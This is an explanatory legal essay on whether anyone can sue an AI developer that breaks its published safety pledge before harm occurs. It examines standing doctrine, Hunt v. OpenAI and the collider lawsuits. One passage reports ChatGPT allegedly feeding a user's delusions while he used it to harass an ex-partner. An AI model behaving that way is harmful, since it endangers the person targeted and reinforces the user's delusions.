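# Standing, injury and remedies when an AI safety pledge is broken before any harm

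## What a court requires before it will enforce a safety pledge

A safety pledge is an AI developer's public promise to do, or not do, something in order to prevent serious harm from its AI systems. Developers make most of these pledges in safety frameworks, which are published documents that set out each company's risk thresholds and the safeguards it promises at each threshold. Enforcing a pledge in court is difficult when the developer breaks it before any harm has occurred. US courts mostly settle disputes between an injured person and whoever caused the injury, and in these cases there may be nobody injured and no loss to compensate.

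Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit evaluator that first proposed such frameworks. Nine of the twelve companies commit to hold back a release if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready, and eight commit to halt development.

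OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the usual if-then commitments. OpenAI tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and defines a High and a Critical threshold in each. A model reaches High in the first area, for example, once it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy models that reach a High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". For biological and chemical risks, this requires safeguards against misuse that meet a standard in the framework's appendix. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

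OpenAI applied these rules in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. By August 18 it had also put its largest planned training run on hold, and it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework. It released Astra on September 3 as its first model at the Critical level. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model's protections as significantly stronger. Whether pausing some of the work counted as the promised halt depends on when one thinks OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, and a judge could struggle to settle that from the wording alone.

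AI safety frameworks commonly use wording that leaves the company discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds goes to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Google could arguably comply with that wording while releasing a dangerous model that its reviewers had wrongly approved.

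Companies can also rewrite their pledges. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next capability level, and that it issued a substantially changed framework in February 2026. A plaintiff would therefore have to work out which version was in force on the day the model was released.

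### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the wording is clear and the developer has plainly broken it. Four separate questions remain:

1. Does the pledge legally bind the developer?
2. Does this plaintiff have standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute for the court to hear it?
3. Does a cause of action exist, meaning a legal rule that entitles this person to sue over this wrong?
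4. Which remedy can the court give to a plaintiff who wins?

Publishing a policy document does not by itself bind a company. A pledge can become a duty through a contract with customers, through laws against deceiving consumers, or through a statute written for the purpose, such as California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to comply with their own frameworks. OpenAI wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European Union law. It has its own release condition, which rules out deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further mitigations bring that risk down. Whether a given pledge is binding is a large subject in itself, so the discussion below assumes that a binding duty exists, or at least that a plaintiff claims one does, and examines standing, causes of action and remedies.

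A person can meet one of these requirements and fail the next. A customer who has lost money has an obvious stake, but if only the attorney general can enforce the statute, the customer has no cause of action under it. Conversely, a statute may allow "any person" to sue, but a federal court may still dismiss the suit for lack of standing.

In *Davis v. Passman* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the right to sue and the availability of damages as separate questions. A former congressional aide alleged that her employer had dismissed her because she was a woman. The Court held that she had a cause of action directly under the Fifth Amendment, and then separately that damages were a suitable remedy if she proved her case. It described the cause-of-action question as "analytically distinct and prior to" the question of relief. Judges since then have not always separated the two questions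 so clearly.

### The federal test for standing

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and the standing rules derive from those words. The usual statement of the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The case concerned the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to consult government wildlife officials so that projects the agencies fund do not jeopardize a protected species. An Interior Department rule had limited this duty to projects in the United States or on the high seas, and conservation groups sued to restore it for projects in other countries.

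To show injury, the groups relied on two of their members. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt in 1986 and hoped to go back and see one. Amy Skilbred had been to Sri Lanka in 1981 and intended to return, hoping to see an elephant and a leopard. When a lawyer asked Skilbred for a date, she said there was a civil war and she would not be going the next year.

The groups lost. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, set out three things that every plaintiff in federal court must establish:

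- Injury in fact: the invasion of a legally protected interest, which must be concrete, must affect the plaintiff in a personal and individual way, and must be actual or imminent.
- Causation: a link that makes the injury fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and not to the independent action of some third party who is not before the court.
- Redressability: a likelihood, as opposed to a speculative chance, that a favorable decision will redress the injury.

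Kelly and Skilbred failed on imminence because their "some day" intentions, without concrete plans, were too vague. The Court has since described imminent harm as "certainly impending". It also rejected the argument that anyone with a professional interest in a species could sue over a threat to it anywhere in the world. The plaintiff has the burden of proof on all three elements, and that burden grows as the case goes on. General allegations may be enough at the outset. At summary judgment, when the judge decides whether the case needs a trial, the plaintiff must produce sworn statements or other evidence of specific facts, and at trial must prove them.

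All three elements of standing pose problems for someone who wants to challenge an AI release. The risk of an engineered epidemic falls on everybody, so it is hard to call the injury personal, and nobody can say when it would happen. The harm would often be caused directly by a criminal misusing the model, which allows the developer to blame an independent third party. Redress depends on how the developer released the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights (the numerical values that make up the model), no court order to the company will retrieve the copies.

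The frameworks themselves may help plaintiffs, at least on misuse. In tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, courts tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that AI companies openly acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, which makes it harder for them to claim they could not have foreseen it. But this argument concerns liability, and a plaintiff can make it only after meeting the standing test.

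*Lujan* also limits what Congress can do for such plaintiffs. The Endangered Species Act's citizen-suit provision, on its face, allowed anybody to sue over a violation, and the lower court had thought that was enough for standing. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a plaintiff with no concrete injury cannot sue to vindicate the public interest, because that is the job of Congress and the President.

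But officials do not always do that job. *Standing and Spending* (2013), a law review article, quotes a passage on the same problem in administrative law. A local authority that improperly licenses indecent films wrongs the public but nobody in particular, and if nobody has standing, the authority can ignore the law with impunity. An AI developer that breaks a pledge to the whole world is in a similar position unless an official steps in.

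Standing may be easier to establish in state courts. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that Article III does not bind them, even when they decide questions of federal law. Each state sets its own standing rules, and some have dropped the federal test. The North Carolina Supreme Court, following an Oregon decision, held that the state's constitution contains no injury-in-fact requirement, as the Institute for Justice's *State Con Law Case of the Week* reports. The requirement that remains there is "prudential", a matter of judicial restraint rather than constitutional law. A plaintiff who has standing in state court still needs a cause of action.

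### What a court can order

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is the most direct way for a court to keep a model off the market before the model contributes to any harm. A preliminary or temporary injunction applies until the court decides the case.

Damages are money for the plaintiff, usually to compensate for a loss. Someone who has lost nothing will therefore usually struggle to collect any.

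Disgorgement is a court order that a wrongdoer give up its gain from the wrong, regardless of how much the plaintiff lost. If a developer releases a model in breach of its safety pledge, that gain might be the model's subscription revenue.

A civil penalty is money that a wrongdoer pays to the state for breaking a law. The state does not have to prove that anyone suffered a loss, so penalties suit a breach with no victims, provided a legislature has authorized them.

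### A release with no victims

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in its safety framework not to release any model that can give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon unless a filter that blocks such requests is running. The company's own tests show that its new model crosses that threshold. The filter is late and a competitor is about to launch, so the company releases the model to paying subscribers without it. Months later, nobody has used the model to make a weapon, and no one has fallen ill. These facts deliberately favor critics of the release, since nobody disputes where the threshold lies or whether the filter was missing.

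A resident of the country who has never used the product might be the first to complain. The resident objects to being exposed to danger and wants an injunction. In federal court, the resident would have to show that the danger is imminent and in some way personal. A cause of action would also be hard to establish. Tort law is the natural choice, but as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a tort plaintiff must show an injury and a causal chain leading back to the defendant, and the resident has no illness or damaged property to point to.

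A paying subscriber is in a better position, because lost money is a concrete and personal injury, and contract law and consumer-protection statutes offer causes of action. The subscriber would have to show that the pledge was part of the bargain, or that the company misled its customers, and that a model without the filter was worth less than the price. Even a fully successful claim could end in a modest refund and leave the model online.

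An advocacy group's expertise and long concern about AI will not give it standing in federal court. *Lujan* requires evidence that at least one member would be directly affected, apart from that member's special interest in the subject. The group could look for such a member or for an injury to the organization itself. It could also sue in a state with looser standing rules, under a state statute that allows organizations to bring the claim.

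A state attorney general does not need to find an injured person if a statute authorizes the state to sue. The attorney general must show that the developer broke a law the office has power to enforce, and can then ask for whatever that law provides, typically civil penalties or an injunction. But the attorney general may decline to sue, whether because the office is busy or because the attorney general disagrees that the release was dangerous, and a worried resident generally cannot force the office to act.

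### Too early, then too late

Timing makes these problems worse. On the day after the release, an injunction could still do some good, but the resident has no injury that a federal court will readily recognize. If someone uses the model to start an epidemic a year later, people who are ill or bereaved will have little difficulty establishing standing. But an injunction cannot undo the epidemic, and damages may cover little of the loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a company can pay out only what it has, and that judges sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. A tort claim can also take years, occasionally decades, to reach a final judgment.

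Safety frameworks address the harms for which a later lawsuit is least useful. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or nobody would have a feasible way to put it right.

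A lawsuit that nobody can bring until after a disaster may still help to prevent it, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful beforehand. This works fairly well for ordinary accidents, but badly when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that an epidemic would cost $5 trillion, that the developer is worth $500 billion, and that the missing filter would have cut the chance of the epidemic by one in a thousand. The filter is worth $5 billion to society (a thousandth of $5 trillion). But the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so the filter saves it at most $500 million in expected damages. If the filter costs $1 billion, a company that considered only its legal exposure would leave it out.

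## A resident asks a court to hold OpenAI to its safety promises: Hunt v. OpenAI

On May 6, 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident and public policy lawyer who campaigns on AI safety, filed a lawsuit very similar to the hypothetical resident's. He asked the federal court in Honolulu to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company made them safer. He represented himself and did not allege that ChatGPT had already harmed him.

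Hunt gave his reasons in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay in Scientific American. For two years he had worked with state legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and to write the precautionary principle into AI regulation, so that Hawaii could act before any harm occurred. The bills failed early, and he thought Congress and the president were doing nothing useful either, so he sued.

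Hunt wanted a pause that would last until OpenAI adopted measures it had itself said were needed. The most specific was to reinstate a commitment of computing power to safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and had promised the work 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Hunt also wanted OpenAI to follow the plan in its earlier publication *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, reform its governance, guard against the manipulation of elections, and develop protocols to protect Hawaii's cultural and natural resources. He wrote that all of this would simply hold the company to standards it had publicly endorsed, which is a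 fair description of the computing pledge but a stretch for the Hawaii protocols.

The pledge played a much smaller part in the lawsuit itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Hunt asked for an injunction that would last until OpenAI could show it had adopted "comprehensive safety measures". He made five claims, all under state law. Three were product claims for defective design, negligent design and failure to warn. The other two were public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with a public right, and breach of Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which comes from a constitutional duty to conserve natural resources. None of the claims depended on OpenAI owing anyone a duty to keep a promise. The abandoned commitments were background evidence that the company had grown careless, and the judge's ruling does not mention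 the 20 percent figure.

### The arguments before the ruling

Hunt had requested a temporary restraining order, a short emergency injunction, with his complaint. Two weeks later he replaced the complaint with an amended version. That made the request moot, and he did not file another before the court ruled. The court therefore did not decide in the first round of the case whether to order ChatGPT switched off in Hawaii.

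OpenAI moved to dismiss on June 17. It argued that Hunt had alleged no sufficient injury and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, as MLex, a legal news service, reported in *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Hunt replied that Hawaii's courts already had the legal framework they needed. MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) quotes him citing the "landmark 2024 Nāwahine Settlement", which ended a suit by young people over carbon emissions from transport. His public trust claim later failed because OpenAI, unlike the defendant in that suit, is not a state agency.

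In August the two sides argued over whether the dispute belonged in court. OpenAI relied on the political question doctrine, under which federal judges leave some disputes to the elected branches. Hunt pointed out that the US Senate had just removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. According to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI answered that this argument "lacks merit" because his grievances still rested on "policy choices and value determinations". Hunt's point was weak, since a state's freedom to pass AI laws does not give a resident the right to sue when the state hasn't passed any. On September 17 the court dismissed the case for lack of standing, without holding a hearing or deciding the political question.

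### Harms that "could" happen

The judge assumed that Hunt's factual allegations were true and asked whether they would establish standing. To answer this, the judge relied mostly on *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which the U.S. Supreme Court applied the "certainly impending" standard strictly.

The plaintiffs in *Clapper*, who were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups, challenged a law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They feared it would pick up their own calls and emails with foreign contacts. The Court found this fear too speculative, by five votes to four. For the harm to occur, the government would have to target those particular contacts, choose to use this law rather than another, win approval from the surveillance court, succeed in the interception, and catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs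 had spent money on precautions, such as flying abroad to talk in person. The Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. By the same logic, a Honolulu resident who stocked up on masks for fear of an engineered epidemic could not sue OpenAI to recover the cost.

The judge quoted eight of Hunt's allegations and emphasized the hedging word in each. Hunt alleged, for example, that professional jobs "could" disappear, that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian cultural knowledge, that tourism faced "potential" disruption, and that the state's military importance raised concerns about systems that "might" affect defense infrastructure. The court held that each harm depended on a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities", a phrase from *Clapper*, and that the economic and social harms were also too general to be concrete.

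The complaint would still have failed if Hunt had written "will" instead of "could." Judges at this stage accept facts, such as a layoff or a threatening message, but they can disregard a bare conclusion, however confidently the plaintiff words it. Hunt was honest to use cautious verbs, because he was making forecasts.

His list of harms was also surprisingly mild for a lawsuit about "potentially irreversible" danger. The passages the judge quoted concern jobs, tourism, language, misinformation and inequality. The court did not ask whether a small but well-supported chance of mass death could count as an injury, so the ruling gives little guidance on how probable a catastrophe must be.

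### Why a danger to the whole state was not personal to Hunt

Even if Hunt had shown that the disruption was certain, he would also have needed to show that it would affect him personally, as *Lujan* requires. Federal courts refuse to hear generalized grievances, in which the plaintiff shares a complaint with the general public and suffers no distinct harm. The judge found that Hunt had not explained how AI's risks to Hawaii would affect him differently from any other resident.

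The rule does not bar a lawsuit just because there are many victims. If a chemical leak sickens a whole town, every sick person has standing. A less tangible injury can also qualify. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed voters to sue for information that they said a lobbying group had to disclose by law, although any other voter could have made the same complaint. Standing is harder to establish when a harm is both widely shared and abstract, as Hunt's harms were.

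Hunt argued that his specialized knowledge of AI safety and his long advocacy set him apart from his neighbors. The court found no federal case that supported this argument and several that went against it. In one of them, *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), the plaintiff was a computer specialist who feared that the Defense Department would launch nuclear missiles based on a computer warning. The appeals court held that his "computer expertise" did not entitle him to sue and called his professional insight irrelevant. The logic seems right, because knowing more about a danger does not expose a person to more of it.

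Hunt also cited decisions of the Hawaii Supreme Court, which he read as giving standing to people with technical expertise and a record of involvement in a public issue. The federal judge did not say whether Hunt's reading was correct. It made no difference, because a plaintiff in federal court must meet the stricter federal test even when every claim comes from state law.

The judge ended this part of the ruling by quoting *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal court in northern California dismissed a complaint that dealt partly with AI's risks to humanity. The California judge accepted that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society" but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Developers will no doubt keep quoting that line, but it has limited weight as precedent. One federal trial court does not bind another, and in that passage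 the judge criticised the policy grievances in the pleadings without working through the test for injury.

### The objection that competitors would carry on

A plaintiff with a real injury must also show that the court's order would probably remedy it. OpenAI observed that Hunt had not claimed it was the only company offering AI to the public, or that its competitors had adequate safeguards. If a court ordered OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Hawaii, people there could use another company's chatbot.

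Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market, and that an order against a major contributor to a problem is worthwhile even if other contributors remain. He cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which a state won the right to challenge federal inaction on greenhouse gases. The judge answered that Congress had authorized that type of challenge but nothing comparable here. The court held that Hunt had not explained how an order limited to OpenAI and Hawaii would fix the problems he described, especially while similar companies could keep operating.

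Applied as a general rule, this objection would make it hard for anyone to sue an AI developer over a risk. If five companies each created a fifth of some danger, each could point to the other four, and no order against a single company would do enough. The objection is strong for lost jobs, since an employer who wants to replace staff with ChatGPT will use another product if it has to. It is weaker if a developer's own tests show that its new model can do something dangerous that no competitor's model can do. Blocking that model would remove the danger until a competitor caught up, which might take only a few months but would still benefit the plaintiff.

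The limit to Hawaii probably made the request look more modest, but it created a separate problem, because someone in California could still have used the same model to design a pathogen that spread to Hawaii.

### The second attempt

The judge dismissed the complaint but gave Hunt until October 8 to file a second amended one, because she thought he could conceivably describe an injury that was imminent and personal. Courts usually read filings by people without lawyers generously, but she warned Hunt that she would not do so for him because he is an attorney, and that he might not get another chance to amend if he again failed to show standing.

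She did dismiss the public trust claim permanently. The doctrine imposes duties on the state and its agencies, so a private company cannot breach it. Hunt had argued that government bodies across Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of them.

Hunt filed the new complaint and again asked for a restraining order. On October 9 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to the litigation newsletter Mealey's (*Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI repeated the two arguments that had succeeded the first time. It said that the harms still lay in the future and that removing one company from Hawaii would not prevent them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025).

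As of early December 2026, no ruling on the second amended complaint or the request for a restraining order has surfaced, and MLex's case file on the suit, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows no outcome. A judge would be unlikely to leave an emergency request unanswered for more than a year, so the court has probably ruled without the legal press noticing. It probably didn't grant the request, because an order removing ChatGPT from an entire state would have been hard to miss.

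### Concerned bystanders

The principle behind the dismissal comes from *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). A group of doctors who opposed abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. They neither prescribed nor took the drug. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that they lacked standing. It explained that federal courts screen out people who have only a "general legal, moral, ideological, or policy objection", so that "concerned bystanders" cannot use lawsuits to advance their values.

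Hunt's case shows why someone might want such a rule. The injunction he sought would have taken ChatGPT away from everyone in Hawaii, including people who rely on it at work, none of whom had a say in the case. The judge would have had to decide what counted as comprehensive safety measures, with only Hunt and OpenAI to advise her. The state's legislators had also recently passed up a chance to adopt Hunt's ideas. Someone who thinks they were foolish might still hesitate to let any one resident overrule them, since the next resident might ask a court to forbid safety testing.

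Hunt's best answer was that a court would be making much less policy if it enforced a promise. OpenAI chose the 20 percent figure itself, and checking whether the superalignment team received that computing power would be closer to an audit than to legislation. But this argument works only for a plaintiff who sues on the promise, and Hunt asked for much more than its enforcement.

The strongest objection to the bystander principle is that it leaves no private plaintiff to sue over a risk everyone shares. A company that endangers all of Hawaii is then safer from private lawsuits than one that endangers a single street. Young climate plaintiffs faced the same problem in April 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that they lacked standing. Their lawyers said the decision left life-threatening harms "without judicial review" (Our Children's Trust,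 *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Grants Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this objection, which it called the "if not us, who?" argument, in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. It said that a lack of other plaintiffs is no reason to find standing. On this view, some problems belong to voters and officials. That is easier to accept for a drug than for a single disaster, after which nobody could sue in time to protect others. If mifepristone were dangerous, it would sooner or later injure a patient, and she could sue while the drug was still on sale and other patients could still benefit.

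Courts apply the rule to powerful plaintiffs too. On April 30, 2025, a week before Hunt filed, the US government sued Hawaii in the same federal court to stop the state from suing fossil fuel companies over climate change. A different judge dismissed the case for lack of standing in *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026). She wrote that the government's injury was an "abstract, theoretical future harm", as quoted in UPI's *Judge blocks Trump administration's pre-emptive lawsuit against Hawaii*.

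### Would a narrower complaint have worked?

Hunt's complaint covered jobs, tourism, language, elections and infrastructure, so its failure does not settle how a court would rule on a suit about one broken pledge. For example, a resident might sue only over the 20 percent commitment, with internal records proving that the superalignment team never received the computing power.

The records would prove the breach, but not that it hurt her. She would need to show that the missing research would have produced a working safety method, that OpenAI would have used it, and that the method would have prevented an accident that is about to injure her. That chain is at least as long as the one in *Clapper*. A clear legal violation also does not make up for a missing injury. In November 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the publisher Raw Story, which had accused OpenAI of stripping authors' names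 and copyright notices from thousands of its articles in violation of a copyright statute. *HUGE RULING ON AI!* (National Law Review, 2024) explains that Raw Story lacked standing because it had not shown concrete harm.

The resident could point to a harm that has already happened, but the breach must have caused it. A translator in Honolulu who had lost her clients to ChatGPT would have a concrete and personal injury. But she would have lost them even if OpenAI had spent a fifth of its computing power on safety, because ChatGPT translated well enough to replace her. A court would say that her loss was not traceable to the broken pledge.

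Like the subscriber in the hypothetical case, a customer who paid more for her subscription because of the pledge has better prospects. The point about competitors does not affect her claim, since a refund from OpenAI would make up her loss whatever Google does. She would have more trouble getting an injunction, which requires a likely future injury. In *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018), a case about wipes sold as "flushable", the Ninth Circuit held that a shopper whom a label has already misled can sometimes seek an injunction, because she still cannot trust that label the next time she shops. But such an order targets the misleading statement, so OpenAI could comply by deleting the promise from its website without making the model any safer.

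One case suggests that judges worry less about whether a user could switch to a competing chatbot when they can see who is in danger and from whom. In April 2026 a woman told a California state court that she was in immediate danger from an ex-boyfriend, who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions. Within about a week the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The judge granted the order even though the man could presumably have signed up with a competitor. But it was a temporary order from a state court, and it barely burdened OpenAI, which had already suspended the account, so it does not prove that a federal court would block access to a whole model.

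A candidate for office in Hawaii might have built a similar case on Hunt's allegation that OpenAI dropped guardrails against misinformation in April 2025. If opponents were already using ChatGPT to fabricate stories about her, and the election was weeks away, the injury would be personal and imminent. She would still need evidence that the old guardrails would have blocked those stories, and OpenAI would argue that her opponents could use another chatbot. A plaintiff can weaken that argument by suing several developers. Four advocacy groups did this in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names five developers and relies on past incidents.

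Those groups sued in a state court, as did Florida's attorney general in a *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. Hunt's choice of a federal court may have been his most damaging mistake. All his claims came from Hawaiian law, as did his best authority on standing, though his Scientific American essay called the federal courts an appropriate venue because the issues involved interstate commerce. OpenAI could have moved a state case to federal court, since the parties came from different states. But a federal judge who finds no standing in a case moved this way normally has to send it back to the state court, where Hunt could have made his argument about expertise to judges with the power to accept it.

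## The collider lawsuits: how likely must a catastrophe be to count as an injury?

Hunt's case left open how likely a catastrophe must be before someone can sue over it. In March 2008, Walter Wagner, a former nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, had asked the same court to stop the Large Hadron Collider because they feared it would destroy the Earth.

The collider is a 27-kilometer ring of magnets under the French-Swiss border. CERN, a European intergovernmental laboratory, built it to smash subatomic particles together at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. The plaintiffs thought a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet. They also feared two hypothetical particles, a "strangelet" that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself and a magnetic monopole that might set off a runaway breakdown of protons. As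 Ashley Tan explained on the website of the law journal MTTLR, CERN answered that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider could produce have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it.

### Why the collider case failed

The plaintiffs needed an American law that applied to a laboratory near Geneva. They chose the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation had helped pay for the collider, and the plaintiffs said this meant the agencies had to do such a study. They also relied on the European Union's precautionary principle, but the judge rejected that claim at the hearing because the principle had never become part of US law.

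In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the rest of the case that September. The judge held that US funding and control were too limited to make the collider a major federal action, so the court had no jurisdiction. The US government had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent, and an earlier court had found even 10 percent too little. It had an observer's seat on CERN's council but no vote. The judge did not reach the government's argument that the plaintiffs lacked standing. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that it belonged in the political process.

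Even if the plaintiffs had won, the statute would only have required a pause while the agencies wrote their study, as Eric Johnson (2009) points out in *The Black Hole Case*, a law review article about the dispute.

Wagner appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010) that he lacked standing. The court said he needed "some credible threat of harm" but had alleged, at most, that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". It held that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury in fact. Even with a real injury, Wagner would still have lost, because the US government had no control over CERN. Nobody had properly served CERN, so a ruling for Wagner would not have bound the one organization that could switch the collider off.

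The three-page decision does not bind later courts and gives no figure for how likely a threat must be before it is credible. The science was also very one-sided. A group of physicists that included two Nobel laureates told the appeals court that "all credible scientific evidence" contradicted Wagner's hypothesis, according to *But the World Might Explode*, the Atlantic Legal Foundation's summary of the brief it filed for them. *Sancho* may therefore show only that judges will not act on a fear that nearly every expert rejects.

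### "Certainly impending" or a "substantial risk"

Taken literally, the "certainly impending" standard that the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Clapper* would rule out almost any lawsuit over a catastrophe. But the Court also used softer wording in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), in which an anti-abortion group challenged an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns before the state had punished it for making any. Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that a future injury can be enough for standing if it is "certainly impending" or there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur.

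*Susan B. Anthony List* showed that the softer standard was still the law. *Clapper* had left "substantial confusion" on that point, according to *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5*, a SCOTUSblog commentary published the day after the decision.

The Ohio group had unusually strong facts, though. It named the statements it planned to make, the law arguably prohibited them, and someone had already filed a complaint against it during a recent election. So the Court did not have to say how large a risk must be to count as substantial. The softer wording could matter a great deal to someone who faces a one-in-four chance of harm, but it probably does nothing for someone whose chance is one in a million.

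### One chance in 200,000

A lower court, the D.C. Circuit, accepted a surprisingly small probability of harm in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The case concerned methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests and that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had agreed to stop producing it by 2005 except for uses that the treaty's members accepted as critical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used that exception to allow 16.8 million pounds of new production and consumption. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, said this was too much. Its expert expected the decision to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

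The court at first dismissed the case because the risk to NRDC's members in any one year seemed trivial. NRDC asked for a rehearing, and the EPA's own expert explained that a lifetime figure made more sense than an annual one. The pesticide's makers put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and the EPA put it at 1 in 129,000. The court then held that this risk was enough for standing, and inferred that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule.

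The danger was the same both times. A lifetime risk of 1 in 200,000, spread evenly over seventy years, is about 1 in 14 million a year, but people react very differently to the two numbers. Someone suing over an AI model would also have to choose a period over which to state the risk, and would be wise to choose a long one.

NRDC still lost. It wanted to enforce limits that the treaty's members had agreed on at later meetings, and the court held that those agreements were not law enforceable in US courts. An AI plaintiff could likewise establish standing and still lose because the pledge was not binding.

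### Separate risks and shared ones

NRDC's size mattered because small risks add up across many members. Suppose a group has 490,000 members, each with an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of getting cancer from a pesticide. The expected number of victims is 490,000 divided by 200,000, or 2.45. Each member has a 199,999 in 200,000 chance of escaping, so the chance that they all escape is that fraction multiplied by itself 490,000 times, or about 9 percent. That leaves about a 91 percent chance that the pesticide will harm at least one member.

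Suppose instead that 1 in 200,000 is the chance of a single event, such as a black hole, that would kill all 490,000 members. The expected number of victims is still 2.45, but the chance that at least one member dies is only 1 in 200,000, or 0.0005 percent.

| Members | Expected victims | Chance of at least one victim if the risks are independent | Chance of at least one victim if one event harms all or none |
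|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.0005% |
| 490,000 | 2.45 | 91% | 0.0005% |
| 5,000,000 | 25 | over 99.99% | 0.0005% |

Recruiting more members therefore helps a group establish standing to sue over a carcinogen, but not over the end of the world.

Many AI catastrophes would fall in between. In the earlier hypothetical, a missing filter raises the chance of an engineered epidemic by one in a thousand. If the epidemic would kill one person in fifty, each member's added risk of death is 1 in 50,000. That is four times the cancer risk that satisfied the court in NRDC's case, and death is much worse than a nonfatal cancer. A group of 490,000 would have about ten expected deaths, but there is a 99.9 percent chance that the missing filter will kill none of them. A judge who counts expected deaths would therefore find the missing filter more dangerous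 than the methyl bromide, while one who asks whether any member will probably die would find almost nothing to worry about.

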